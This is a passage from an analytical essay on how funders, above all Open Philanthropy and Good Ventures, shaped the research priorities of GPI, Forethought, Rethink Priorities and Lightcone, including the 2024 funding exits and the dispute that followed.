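The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its founding director. It favored questions that academics were otherwise unlikely to study, such as how much weight to give the distant future and what to do when moral theories disagree. Over seven years, GPI held 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures. It also ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers and a predoctoral program in economics.

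Open Philanthropy paid part of GPI's running costs. After earlier support in 2022, it made a grant of £2.07 million (about $2.5 million), apparently in February 2023, and later added two more, worth £2.40 million (about $3.1 million). It described GPI's subject as "foundational cause prioritization research" but made these three grants as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, so money budgeted for one group of causes was funding research on how to compare all of them.

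GPI does not seem to have avoided conclusions that its funder might dislike. David Thorstad, one of its philosophers, wrote "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" and a paper challenging the astronomical value that some longtermists place on reducing such risks. His "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" criticizes the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. GPI included all three papers in its final list of publications. An institute that shaped its findings to keep its grants would be unlikely to list them. However, a funder can affect which questions researchers ask without affecting their answers.

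The questions did move toward AI. The final list has 34 different works under its headings for AI and digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences of their own). All but one date from 2023 or later, or were still forthcoming. Of the 40 works on longtermism, existential risk and population ethics, 16 date from 2022 or earlier. Philosophy papers often take years to appear, so the research probably shifted somewhat earlier than these dates suggest.

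The economist Eva Vivalt succeeded Greaves, taking leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she looked forward to building on the community of philosophers and economists that Greaves had created. By the time she resigned for personal reasons, almost two years after arriving, GPI had published a broader research agenda, with more on AI and psychology. She attributed the change to a few hires in each of those fields, who had helped to develop the agenda, and to closer contact with researchers at other universities. Her account leaves open why GPI hired in those fields.

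One reader suspected that funding had caused the changes at GPI. The departing director agreed that funding had become harder to get and that this justified some different decisions at the margin. But she said GPI had other funders, and that Open Philanthropy's website made GPI's funding look more concentrated than it was, partly because a grant could pay for work many years ahead. The grants listed there are therefore a poor basis for estimating Open Philanthropy's share of GPI's income.

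She also said that GPI had decided to run its fellowship for doctoral students less often because it took up a great deal of researchers' time at one point in the year, and most of the benefit came from the few strongest participants. Since many doctorates last about six years, an occasional program could still reach most of the best students. The savings were a side benefit. She had an interest in reassuring people about GPI's finances, but her reasons are specific and plausible. Someone who knew only that money was tight and that GPI had cut back a program would have guessed that a lack of money was the cause.

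The same caution applies to GPI's closing at the end of July 2025, for which its published history gives no reason. Another Oxford center, the Future of Humanity Institute, had closed the year before. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, a longtime researcher there attributed that decision to bureaucratic hurdles. But the two institutes were separate, so this is not evidence that GPI also had trouble with the university.

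Staffing is another possible cause. Adam Bales became acting director when Vivalt left, and an institute without a permanent head may find it harder to plan or raise money several years ahead. Funding may also have contributed, since Vivalt had said it was tighter, but that does not mean a funder refused to renew a grant. The public record does not show that a funder decided to end GPI or that its staff lost faith in its research.

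### Forethought

William MacAskill led the earlier Forethought Foundation, which supported academic research on global priorities. Its researcher Luisa Rodriguez, later a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, studied whether a collapse of civilization would lead directly to human extinction. Rethink Priorities also supported that study, as its co-founder Peter Wildeford (2023) recalled in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session.

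The new Forethought focuses on AI macrostrategy, the study of how advanced AI could change the world as a whole and how people should prepare. MacAskill founded it with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Dalton had represented CEA in Open Philanthropy's 2023 working group, which MacAskill also attended. Davidson had worked on an Open Philanthropy team that produced influential reports on when transformative AI might arrive.

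At its launch, Forethought argued that AI might take over most AI research and development within two to eight years, and that progress in many other technologies could then accelerate. In *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, it predicts that once AI can substitute for human researchers, a century of progress could take only a few years. That could quickly bring new drugs, but also new bioweapons, automated armies and extremely persuasive AI systems. Forethought considers research on how to respond urgent because it thinks society is unprepared. It wants to help people reach a very good future as well as avoid a catastrophe. This aim is closer to the old foundation's research than the field's new name suggests.

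The argument depends on whether automating research would speed up progress that much. Thorstad argued at GPI that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. If he is right, the transition may be slow enough for institutions to adapt, and there is less urgent need for a group devoted to it.

MacAskill seems to have changed his mind, at least in emphasis. In a 2022 essay, "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", he argued that people today are probably not living at the most influential time in history. By 2026, Forethought was saying on its *Careers* page that the arrival of superintelligent AI "might be one of the most important things that ever happens". The two positions are compatible, since an event can be among the most important in history without making the present the best time to act. Still, it is hard to imagine MacAskill using that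 sentence to recruit staff in 2022. AI systems improved enormously in those years, which is reason enough for a change of mind, although neither text describes one.

Forethought's funding is harder to assess. When Forethought launched, a commenter asked why it would not name the two wealthy donors funding it, given how common conflicts of interest are in AI. The complaint is reasonable because, without knowing who the donors are, outsiders cannot judge whether they had wanted an AI group from the start or had money in AI companies.

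In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million to expand and cover its costs until June 2027, or $2.4 million to continue at its existing size. It reported endorsements from Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and both were recommending Forethought to other donors. Forethought has also sought money on Manifund, a public funding site, where the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda supported it.

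Coefficient Giving can endorse a group without Good Ventures funding it. Good Ventures has since become open to considering more macrostrategy proposals case by case, which implies that it was previously less willing to fund the subject. Founders who mainly wanted Good Ventures' money could have picked a subject within AI safety that was easier to get funded. Coefficient Giving may still have influenced Forethought in other ways, because it can introduce a new group to many donors and had worked with several of Forethought's founders for years.

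Forethought has in turn influenced one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees, 80,000 Hours. Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition* reports that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, which placed extreme concentration of power second. So when Forethought, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving all treat a problem as urgent, their judgments are not necessarily independent.

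### How restricted money shapes Rethink Priorities' research

Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded Rethink Priorities in 2018. It has published far more about its finances than GPI or Forethought. It works partly as a consultancy that answers clients' questions and partly as an institute that chooses its own. In its audited *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* for 2022, it still described itself as formed to do research "mainly on improving the welfare and lives of nonhuman animals". By then, however, it held more restricted money for AI than for any other subject.

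Donors gave it $11.5 million that year and restricted $9.4 million of this, or 82%, to particular purposes or periods. At the end of the year it had $7.6 million of restricted money left:

| Purpose | Unspent restricted money ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and related topics | 2.7 | 36% |
| Animal welfare, including insects | 2.3 | 30% |
| Longtermism | 2.0 | 27% |
| Surveys, a student program and other | 0.6 | 7% |

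These balances depend on how quickly each team spent its money as well as on how much donors gave. Some contributions came, directly or indirectly, from a funder that had gone bankrupt, presumably FTX, so Open Philanthropy was not the only donor interested in AI or longtermism.

Open Philanthropy was Rethink Priorities' largest funder in 2023, according to Kieran Greig (2023), in *Rethink Priorities' 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps*. Its exact share is difficult to calculate because some of the money may have arrived through intermediaries. Grantable's *Rethink Priorities*, which compiles US tax filings, lists $42.5 million in grants from 2020 to 2024. Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund account for 17% under their own names, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts donor-advised funds, accounts for another 49%. The total would be 17% if none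 of that 49% came from Good Ventures and 66% if all of it did, not counting anything that arrived through other intermediaries.

In the 2023 question session, someone asked Wildeford whether donors determined the organization's priorities. He answered that Rethink Priorities, like nearly any organization, had to "follow the money" and that its reliance on restricted funds led it to match donors' priorities. He saw some good in this, because donors provided an independent check on the organization's judgment. But he thought their priorities were unlikely to be the best ones, and he worried that donors would steer the organization more than he wanted.

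He also explained why it was sensible to accept such money. Rethink Priorities could not move a restricted grant to another department, so turning one down would not help any other cause. Suppose its leaders want to spend equally on animals and AI, and donors offer $6 million for AI, $2 million for animals and $2 million without restrictions. Even if the leaders put all the unrestricted money into animal research, AI gets 60% of the budget. Refusing $2 million of the AI money would make spending on the two causes equal, but it would not help animals. An organization's spending can therefore come to reflect its donors' priorities even if its leaders keep their own and make a sensible decision about every grant.

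The departments depended on different kinds of money, and global health relied on commissions. According to Rethink Priorities' *5 years of RP*, that team had completed 23 reports by mid-2023, and Open Philanthropy had commissioned 78% of them, on topics such as hypertension and weather forecasting. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy gave another $670,000 for general support and research on health and wellbeing. The work would help the funder choose causes within its health portfolio, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — General and Research Support (2023)*. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for advice that could change its mind, which makes it harder to argue that it was imposing its views on researchers.

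Small donors paid for much of the work that Rethink Priorities considered its most original. A fundraising appeal by Wildeford (Rethink Priorities, 2023) listed research on whether invertebrates can suffer, how to weigh the welfare of different species, and how to compare the cost-effectiveness of very different causes. Institutions had historically not funded these projects or the organization's three surveys about AI, so some of its AI work also began without a large funder.

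According to the appeal, staff often tried out an idea with unrestricted money from small donors, and large funders became interested only once the work had reached a certain maturity. Large funders could therefore decide which of the staff's ideas grew into departments, even if they proposed none themselves. Funders can change an organization by favoring some of its teams, just as they can change a movement by favoring some of its organizations.

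The appeal indicates which teams large funders had left short of money. Rethink Priorities asked for about $2.4–2.5 million for specific work, not counting the cost of publishing finished reports. This included $948,000 for animal welfare, $700,000 for the team that compares causes and $405,000 for global health. AI governance accounted for only $129,000, or about 5%, although AI made up 23% of spending that year. Wildeford considered AI the most pressing problem, so the small request probably meant that other donors were already paying for most of that work. Longtermist donors could also ask privately about more speculative projects.

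Funding restrictions also limited what Rethink Priorities published. Clients often allowed it to publish its reports but did not pay for the extra writing, so publishing one cost $1,000 to $10,000 in unrestricted money. In 2023, a little over half of its research was not public. The global health team alone had about 20 reports it wanted to release.

Donors' preferences can affect how an organization spends even unrestricted money. Rethink Priorities planned to spend about $915,000 on invertebrates through the end of 2026, all from gifts made for that purpose. It decided not to add unrestricted money, partly because it had little and needed reserves, and partly because of the preferences of several important donors who gave unrestricted funds. CEA's chief executive had treated general support from the catastrophic-risks program similarly.

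In *5 years of RP*, Rethink Priorities' leaders wrote that "heavy reliance on a few donors" limited which projects they could take on, and that their impact would be severely limited if a major donor lost interest. In the appeal, Wildeford described his fundraising as a fight for an "intellectually independent" organization. He added that the leaders sometimes disagreed with their funders about which work was most valuable, and thought their own judgment might be right.

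Rethink Priorities' global health team provides the best evidence of how a change of clients affects research. In 2023 Rethink Priorities feared that the team would not survive in its existing form without money to look for clients beyond Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. In 2025 the team completed 12 commissions. It studied education for girls and access to credit for women in East Africa for the Gates Foundation, and access to reproductive health products for the Packard Foundation. The team still worked for Open Philanthropy, but the new clients had brought new subjects. Nothing suggests that its researchers had first changed their views on the importance of earlier subjects such as hypertension.

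### How the AI work grew and became independent

Money from large funders helped start Rethink Priorities' AI work. The organization credited EA Funds and Open Philanthropy with trusting it to open whole departments, including AI governance. In its plans for 2022, it described its AI and global health teams as directly focused on finding good opportunities for donors. At the time, many effective altruists thought the movement had more money than good ways to spend it, so a research group had an obvious reason to help find more.

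Some grants were for narrowly specified topics. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities about $155,000 for research on AI governance with a focus on security features in hardware, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — AI Governance Research (2023)*. The grant was only about 6% of what Rethink Priorities spent on AI that year. By then its AI team mainly aimed to advise governments and AI companies on upcoming decisions, and it worked on US regulation, China, the practices of AI companies and the control of computing power.

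In 2023 Rethink Priorities also decided to devote nearly all its longtermist work to AI. It was no longer working on refuges that could help civilization survive a catastrophe. Wildeford attributed the decision to the organization's own assessment that AI risk was unusually large and urgent, even compared with other threats to human survival. He said it would revisit the decision in later years, and he did not think everyone else should make the same one.

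There is good reason to believe him. At the end of 2022, the organization held $2.0 million for longtermism in addition to its $2.7 million for AI. It could have spent some of the longtermism money on refuges or other risks, unless the underlying grants were narrower than the label in the accounts. Wildeford also donated $1,000 of his own money to each of three AI policy groups and $1,000 to the Humane League. He had just admitted in the same session that donors steered the organization's work, so he was not denying their influence whenever it came up.

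His reasons differed from those 80,000 Hours gave two years later. He gave only a 5% chance that AI capable of causing an existential catastrophe on its own would exist before 2035, and a 50% chance before 2054. In 2022 he had not thought AI risk work was short of funds, but in 2023 he called it surprisingly underfunded. FTX had collapsed in the meantime, so this change probably reflected a real loss of funding.

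Later in 2023, the AI governance team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In March 2024 a reader noticed that Rethink Priorities no longer listed any staff under AI governance or existential security and asked whether it still worked on them. Wildeford replied that those staff now worked under a new name that put them in a better position to have an impact. Rethink Priorities was also providing administrative support to other AI groups, and more than 50 people worked on the AI projects it supported this way. It did not pass unrestricted donations on to these projects.

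Open Philanthropy continued to support IAPS and Rethink Priorities' research on animals, global health, surveys and other subjects. Its *Rethink Priorities General Support (2024)* (2024) records $2.1 million for this work. In late 2025, IAPS was preparing to become fully independent in 2026. The two organizations thought they could achieve more separately, partly because they needed different kinds of operational support. IAPS concentrates on policy in Washington, while Rethink Priorities serves clients in many fields. Nothing in this explanation suggests that a funder demanded the separation or that the organizations disagreed about AI.

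The separation makes Rethink Priorities look as though it moved away from AI:

| Area | Share of spending, 2023 | Share of program spending, 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 29% | 42% |
| AI governance and strategy | 23% | under 1% |
| Global health and development | 16% | 27% |
| Comparing causes and worldviews | 11% | 22% |
| Existential security | 10% | |
| Surveys and data analysis | 9% | 9% |

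The 2025 column leaves out central operations and IAPS, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. But most of the fall in AI's share came from moving the work to a separate organization. Someone counting the organizations that had turned toward AI could therefore classify Rethink Priorities as a broad group that became less interested in AI, and IAPS as a new AI group, although much the same people were doing the work.

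Rethink Priorities also kept some AI research of its own. In 2025 the team that compares causes built a model for assessing whether AI systems might be conscious and estimated how many digital minds could exist by 2050. For 2026 the organization planned more research on AI cognition and more outside projects, mainly on AI risks. Those projects pay Rethink Priorities for administrative support, so it can benefit from growth in AI funding even when no donor asks its own researchers to study AI.

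Rethink Priorities also planned a new AI Strategy team for 2026, to do work outside IAPS's focus on Washington, such as exploring new research questions and helping to start new groups. At the end of September 2025, the team had $15,000 and needed $270,000 for a basic version or $525,000 for the full one. Rethink Priorities chose to return to AI strategy before it had the money for a full team, though in a year when Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety more than tripled.

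## Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024

Rethink Priorities had feared losing a major donor, and this partly happened in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding research on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Rethink Priorities had studied both subjects with the foundation's support. Good Ventures also left several other areas at the same time, some of them connected with AI. The withdrawal had nothing to do with grantees' performance, which is rare, so it is unusually good evidence of how organizations respond when their funding changes. It also led to a long public argument between Moskovitz and people who depended on his funding.

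### What the foundation announced

On 14 June 2024, Berger announced on the EA Forum that Good Ventures would withdraw from a handful of "sub-causes", or specialties within the areas it already supported. It planned to keep increasing its grants in those areas, but by default it would not take up new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Five percent of its 2023 giving was about $29 million.

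A small cut in a foundation's budget can be a large loss for a grantee. A group that worked only on shrimp could lose its main funder even though total spending on farm animals stayed the same. Good Ventures had already told the grantees it was withdrawing, and wrote that the decision was not a judgment on the value of their work.

Good Ventures said it had added areas quickly while trying to give fast enough to eventually spend its whole fortune. Each new specialty took up its leaders' time, and they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. Good Ventures accepted that it was very likely passing up good opportunities and hoped other donors would take some of them.

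Berger apologized to the grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in not foreseeing it. He called this heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. He said his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that took up much of the donors' attention.

### Which areas it left

Neither organization published a full list of the affected areas. Readers asked for one because other donors could not fill gaps they did not know about. Moskovitz declined to go into detail because he expected people in the movement to dispute every distinction he made.

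Outsiders had to piece together the list of affected areas. Berger and Moskovitz named some in the discussion under the announcement. Luke Muehlhauser, who was then working on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, confirmed another that November in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). Grantees described their losses the same month in a forum discussion, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, gave another account. LessWrong is the main meeting place of the rationality community, whose members try to improve their reasoning and have worried about AI for many years.

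| Area | What the funders confirmed | What grantees and commenters reported |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Staff wanted to explore the subject, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it | Rethink Priorities probably lost significant funding |
| Invertebrate welfare | Moskovitz named insects as a subject he lacked conviction about | A complete exit, including farmed shrimp |
| Wild animal welfare | | A complete exit |
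| Rationality community | Moskovitz no longer wanted to be responsible for it | No grants to groups that do almost any community building of this kind |
| Right-of-center AI policy | Good Ventures thought it was the wrong funder for some kinds of advocacy | No grants for anything even slightly right of center |
| Macrostrategy | Berger announced in 2025 that it was open to more proposals | |
| Gene editing | | An exit, though the commenter was unsure whether it covered malaria |

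The only evidence for the last row is one comment. Good Ventures' withdrawal from wild animal welfare is more certain than the empty cell suggests, because a grantee previously funded for this work reported it.

The exits moved money within animal welfare toward more familiar species, but not from animals to AI, as one reader thought. Open Philanthropy replied to that reader that the farm animal welfare budget was not changing and that any money freed by the exits would go to other work on farm animals. Some of the exits were also on the AI side.

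Some animal advocates still thought this was a serious loss. One argued that Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of wild animals, now seems like any other scientific group but would never have existed without earlier work that looked strange to outsiders. The same commenter pointed out that other animal groups were running corporate chicken campaigns before effective altruists funded such campaigns. If that is right, the movement's distinctive contribution to animal welfare came largely from the kind of exploratory work its main funder was giving up.

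### Moskovitz's reasons

Some copies of the discussion show Moskovitz's comments as anonymous. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who later interviewed Habryka for a podcast, explained in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* that Moskovitz had deleted his account, and warned that other people's comments were anonymous too. A forum profile under Moskovitz's name shows ten of the comments, including several of the most revealing. The writer of the remaining comments refers to Good Ventures as his foundation, links to one of Moskovitz's essays and replies to people who call him Dustin.

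Moskovitz wrote that he spent some energy on nearly every cause the foundation supported, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. Its national political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it. He had long thought about insect welfare but was not convinced that insects should get money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but the number of such specialties kept growing, and he preferred to leave them to a donor who felt strongly about them. He had deferred for a long time "until it became too much".

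One commenter asked why Moskovitz could not leave such worries to Open Philanthropy, which already did most of the work of choosing grants. He answered that outsiders hold the donor responsible no matter who makes the decision. In 2019 Good Ventures had funded a group that later, in unrelated work, supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed him. He had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker, but his team told him that critics would not accept the separation.

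Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed about ethics as well as image. Moskovitz held himself responsible for what he funded. He wrote that he wanted "agency over our grants" and was tired of discovering that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He thought rationalists tolerated offensive fringe opinions because they tried to judge each idea separately from the person who held it. Habryka answered that anyone who runs a discussion site has to host people they find despicable, and that the community was very selective about whom it respected.

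Many readers summed up Moskovitz's reasons as "PR risk". He rejected the phrase as too narrow and listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources more limited than money. He was partly responsible for the confusion. Habryka had guessed that the donors wanted to avoid work that could harm their reputation or was "weird" in ways that caused other problems. Moskovitz said this was basically right, then retracted his answer when readers noticed only the part about reputation.

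Moskovitz's fuller account fits the decisions better than the summary does. As one commenter noted, most of the previous year's bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping, above all existential risk from AI. A donor who mainly wanted to avoid bad press would have cut those areas first. Moskovitz said he had looked for areas where he had low conviction and the potential for trouble was greatest, and he had strong conviction about AI safety. Reputation still mattered to him. He said he belonged to the "less is less" school of PR, and he had worried that funding work on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious.

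He also wrote that AI safety seemed to deserve more of the foundation's limited resources at that time, and that he already felt more than fully occupied with it. This public statement came from the person whose money supported most of the movement's institutions, nine months before 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI. It cannot have started that change, because staff there had already been discussing it.

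### The donors and their advisers

Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended much of the work that Good Ventures was leaving, so the donors had overruled them. Moskovitz wrote that he had disagreed with the outcomes of too many grants to trust the community's choices by default, and that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment either. Good Ventures had first tried to deal with individual grants, but he found that his impression of a grant when it was made did not predict whether he would later regret it.

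Earlier in 2024, Berger had written that the donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, were more involved than they had recently been, and that some decisions staff used to make alone would now reflect the donors' views. In the June discussion, he said that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy when weighing the exits' costs and benefits. When Habryka predicted that staff would lose a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, a commenter who was apparently Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but said "huge" was a judgment call.

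The announcement also helps to interpret the donors' record of funding nearly every grant that Open Philanthropy has conditionally approved. After Berger asked staff to make a stronger case for grants that used the donors' attention, some proposals would never be recommended. Good Ventures could then approve almost every grant it saw and still have more influence than before.

After the withdrawal, grantees could rely less on a program officer's enthusiasm to protect their funding. Working on AI did not guarantee support either. A group could study how to treat digital minds, or build a forum for AI safety researchers, and still be ineligible for Good Ventures' money. This complicates the idea that organizations turned to AI to secure their income, because funding also depended on which subject within AI they chose. The safest choice was probably mainstream AI safety work at an organization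 with few ties to controversial people.

The episode is less informative about why general organizations moved toward AI. There is no sign that Good Ventures used the exits to push CEA or 80,000 Hours in that direction. The rule against new causes could still favor AI over time, because existing programs could keep growing while Good Ventures would not fund work on newly discovered problems. Global health benefited from the same rule, and the foundation has since promised it billions of dollars.

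### Lightcone and Rethink Priorities after the cuts

Besides LessWrong, Lightcone runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems safe, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Lightcone's main funder had begun to withdraw support before the announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* lists two grants worth $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else.

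Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had taken six months to tell him it would support only LessWrong, and had never asked what his other plans would cost. Because of the lost funding, he largely stopped Lightcone's work on Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to help new donors give money away, though he still believed in it.

The rest of the support ended in 2024. Habryka (2024) wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Good Ventures would not accept any future recommendation to fund Lightcone. The funding for LessWrong and new projects had averaged about $1.3 million a year, a large part of a budget that had fallen to $3 million. Lightcone had spent $8 million a year before 2023, but Good Ventures was only one reason for the decline. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from the FTX Future Fund and spent another 15% on legal fees.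 It also took an advance from another donor to help settle with the FTX estate, which halved its expected income from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its largest remaining supporter.

Habryka argued that the people who knew Lightcone best still thought it was worth funding, including most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety. He was asking for donations and had every reason to say so, but he could point to the funder's own figures. After its 2020 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy had estimated how much each grantee cost for a given amount of influence on their careers:

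| Program | Cost per unit of weighted impact |
|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| CEA and the EA Forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $273 |

These are averages from an early survey, and Open Philanthropy used them as one of many considerations. They do not show what another million dollars would have achieved at LessWrong or 80,000 Hours. But LessWrong cost about half as much per unit as 80,000 Hours on the funder's own measure, so it is hard to explain its exclusion as a judgment about cost-effectiveness, and Moskovitz did not explain it that way. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm.

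Lightcone survived on donations and rental income. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, each gave $1 million in 2023. In 2025, Lightcone's event venue, Lighthaven, took in about $3.2 million from rentals and had costs of about $3.6 million. Lightcone needed $3.1 million in donations that year to cover this shortfall, as well as a postponed $1 million interest payment and about $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects. It raised almost exactly that amount.

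Lightcone remained interested in AI after losing Good Ventures' support. In 2025 it built the website for the AI 2027 scenario, which drew more than nine million views. It also helped launch *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. Lightcone's interest in AI was clearly its own, as one would expect, since its members were worried about AI before most large donors were.

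Rethink Priorities found a partial replacement more quickly. According to a comment in the November discussion of lost funding, Good Ventures had supported much of its recent research on shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund, another grantmaker, had promised to fund the insect work through 2026. Other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding, and work on digital minds had attracted some new money but no long-term commitments. Rethink Priorities kept all three subjects on its agenda, which suggests that its researchers cared about them for their own sake.

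Both organizations kept their priorities after losing a funder, but they are not a random sample. Research on insects and a forum for rationalists attract people with unusual convictions, who may be less likely than others to change their work for money. Both also had other donors to ask. A general movement-building group that depended on Good Ventures for 80% of its budget might have had to close before its staff could choose whether to change priorities.

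### The charge of a chilling effect

Habryka thought the announcement would do more harm through what it discouraged than through the grants it ended. He saw it as closer to a blacklist than a narrowing of priorities, because it excluded particular methods, associations and conclusions even when a group shared the funder's aims. He thought AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions researchers could reach. Research on digital minds, for example, might affect how people should try to control AI systems. Moskovitz replied that he had needed "broad strokes" because he could not know every grantee, and Habryka accepted this as a reasonable description.

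Habryka expanded on the accusation in a podcast the following April. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Elizabeth Van Nostrand (2025) summarized his view that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. According to Habryka, a project then had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy to send someone for a separate episode, but it sent a written response instead.

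The part about staff has some independent support, since Berger had said that they would need a stronger case for grants that took up the donors' attention. Moskovitz went further and wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He had not intended it and said he would try to reduce it. But he said he was relying on Habryka's impression of the staff, because he did not work in their office. His admission therefore shows that he found the charge believable, but it is not independent evidence for it.

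It is harder to establish whether grantees became more cautious as a result. An unpublished list could affect even organizations whose work was not on it. Suppose a group with a $1 million grant considers holding a workshop on digital minds that it values at $20,000. If its staff see a 3% chance that the workshop would cost them the grant, the expected loss is $30,000, so they don't hold it, even if the foundation would not have minded. With a clear list, they would know whether the workshop put the grant at risk.

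Rethink Priorities may be a real example. It later decided not to add unrestricted money to its invertebrate research, partly because of donors' preferences, even though it believed in the work and was legally free to pay for it. It did not name those donors.

The public argument is ambiguous evidence about whether the community was too frightened to speak. The announcement drew 143 comments, many of them critical. But the most persistent critic had already learned that he would get no more of the money. Another person, who claimed to know what Open Philanthropy had told its staff, would not name any sources and wanted to remain anonymous.

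Muehlhauser gave Open Philanthropy's most detailed answer. He wrote that it declined most of the proposals it saw, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental matters, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. He described Good Ventures as among the most flexible of the AI funders his colleagues advised. Those colleagues, he added, had also helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

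A reader noticed that Muehlhauser said he had recommended right-of-center AI policy work to "several funders" but did not mention Good Ventures. The reader did not object to donors having political preferences, but thought a funder this important to a field should state them clearly, because people were planning careers around what it would support. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, might change, and fell far short of the total ban Habryka had described.

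Commenters offered counterexamples to such a ban. Open Philanthropy had supported immigration work at the Niskanen Center, which has libertarian roots, and a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union. These grants show that it had worked with the American right, but they provide little evidence about AI policy after 2023, which was the subject of Habryka's claim. The evidence supports a narrower restriction than the one he alleged.

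Muehlhauser thought the restriction had little practical effect. He said millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-center work on AI risk, but his team had found few good enough proposals despite years of searching. Habryka replied that the team did not know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of the funder's earlier choices. A shortage of good proposals could mean either that few conservatives care about AI risk or that those who do expect rejection and rarely apply.

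They also disagreed about how much other donors could compensate. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team. Other donors supplied a 15% share in 2024, which implies that Habryka's figure was too high for the organization as a whole. But he was trying to count only gifts caused by Open Philanthropy's advice, and his estimate may have been more accurate for catastrophic risks, since most of the outside money went to global health.

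### The partial reopening

On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider some of this work. It would support grants on digital minds, though Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which program should handle them or whether to invite applications. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy. Berger did not think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then directing more money from other donors.

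Good Ventures had stayed out of funding research on digital minds for more than fifteen months. The research continued without its money, at Rethink Priorities for example, so researchers who waited for its approval would have fallen behind those who found funding elsewhere.

All the areas Berger named were at least largely about AI. He did not mention insects, shrimp, wild animals or the rationality community. The 2024 exits had not moved any of the farm animal budget to AI, but the announced reversals mostly helped people who worked on AI. This fits Moskovitz's explanation of his limits, since a donor who already gives most of his attention to AI can consider another question about AI more easily than one about shrimp.

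Lightcone Infrastructure entered 2026 still without Good Ventures' money. It needed about $2 million to keep operating and expected to close if it could not secure at least $1.4 million. *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, its page on one donation platform, shows $1,457,155 raised toward the $2 million goal.

During that appeal, one LessWrong commenter wanted donors to keep Lightcone going but also suggested planning a backup, a good AI safety forum that Coefficient Giving would be willing to fund. The funder's preferences would then have shaped the new forum's design before it had applied for a grant.

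## Attempts to reduce reliance on one funder

Many people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Coefficient Giving, its dominant funder, want the movement to have more funders. Since 2023 they have tried to make an existing grantmaker more independent and to recruit new donors. Meanwhile, AI companies have created a group of potential donors far richer than Good Ventures.

### The separation of EA Funds

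A student group that Open Philanthropy had turned down could apply to EA Funds, but much of the money there also came from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 it supplied 83.5% of the EA Infrastructure Fund's money and 39% of the Long-Term Future Fund's. It later covered all of EA Funds' operating costs.

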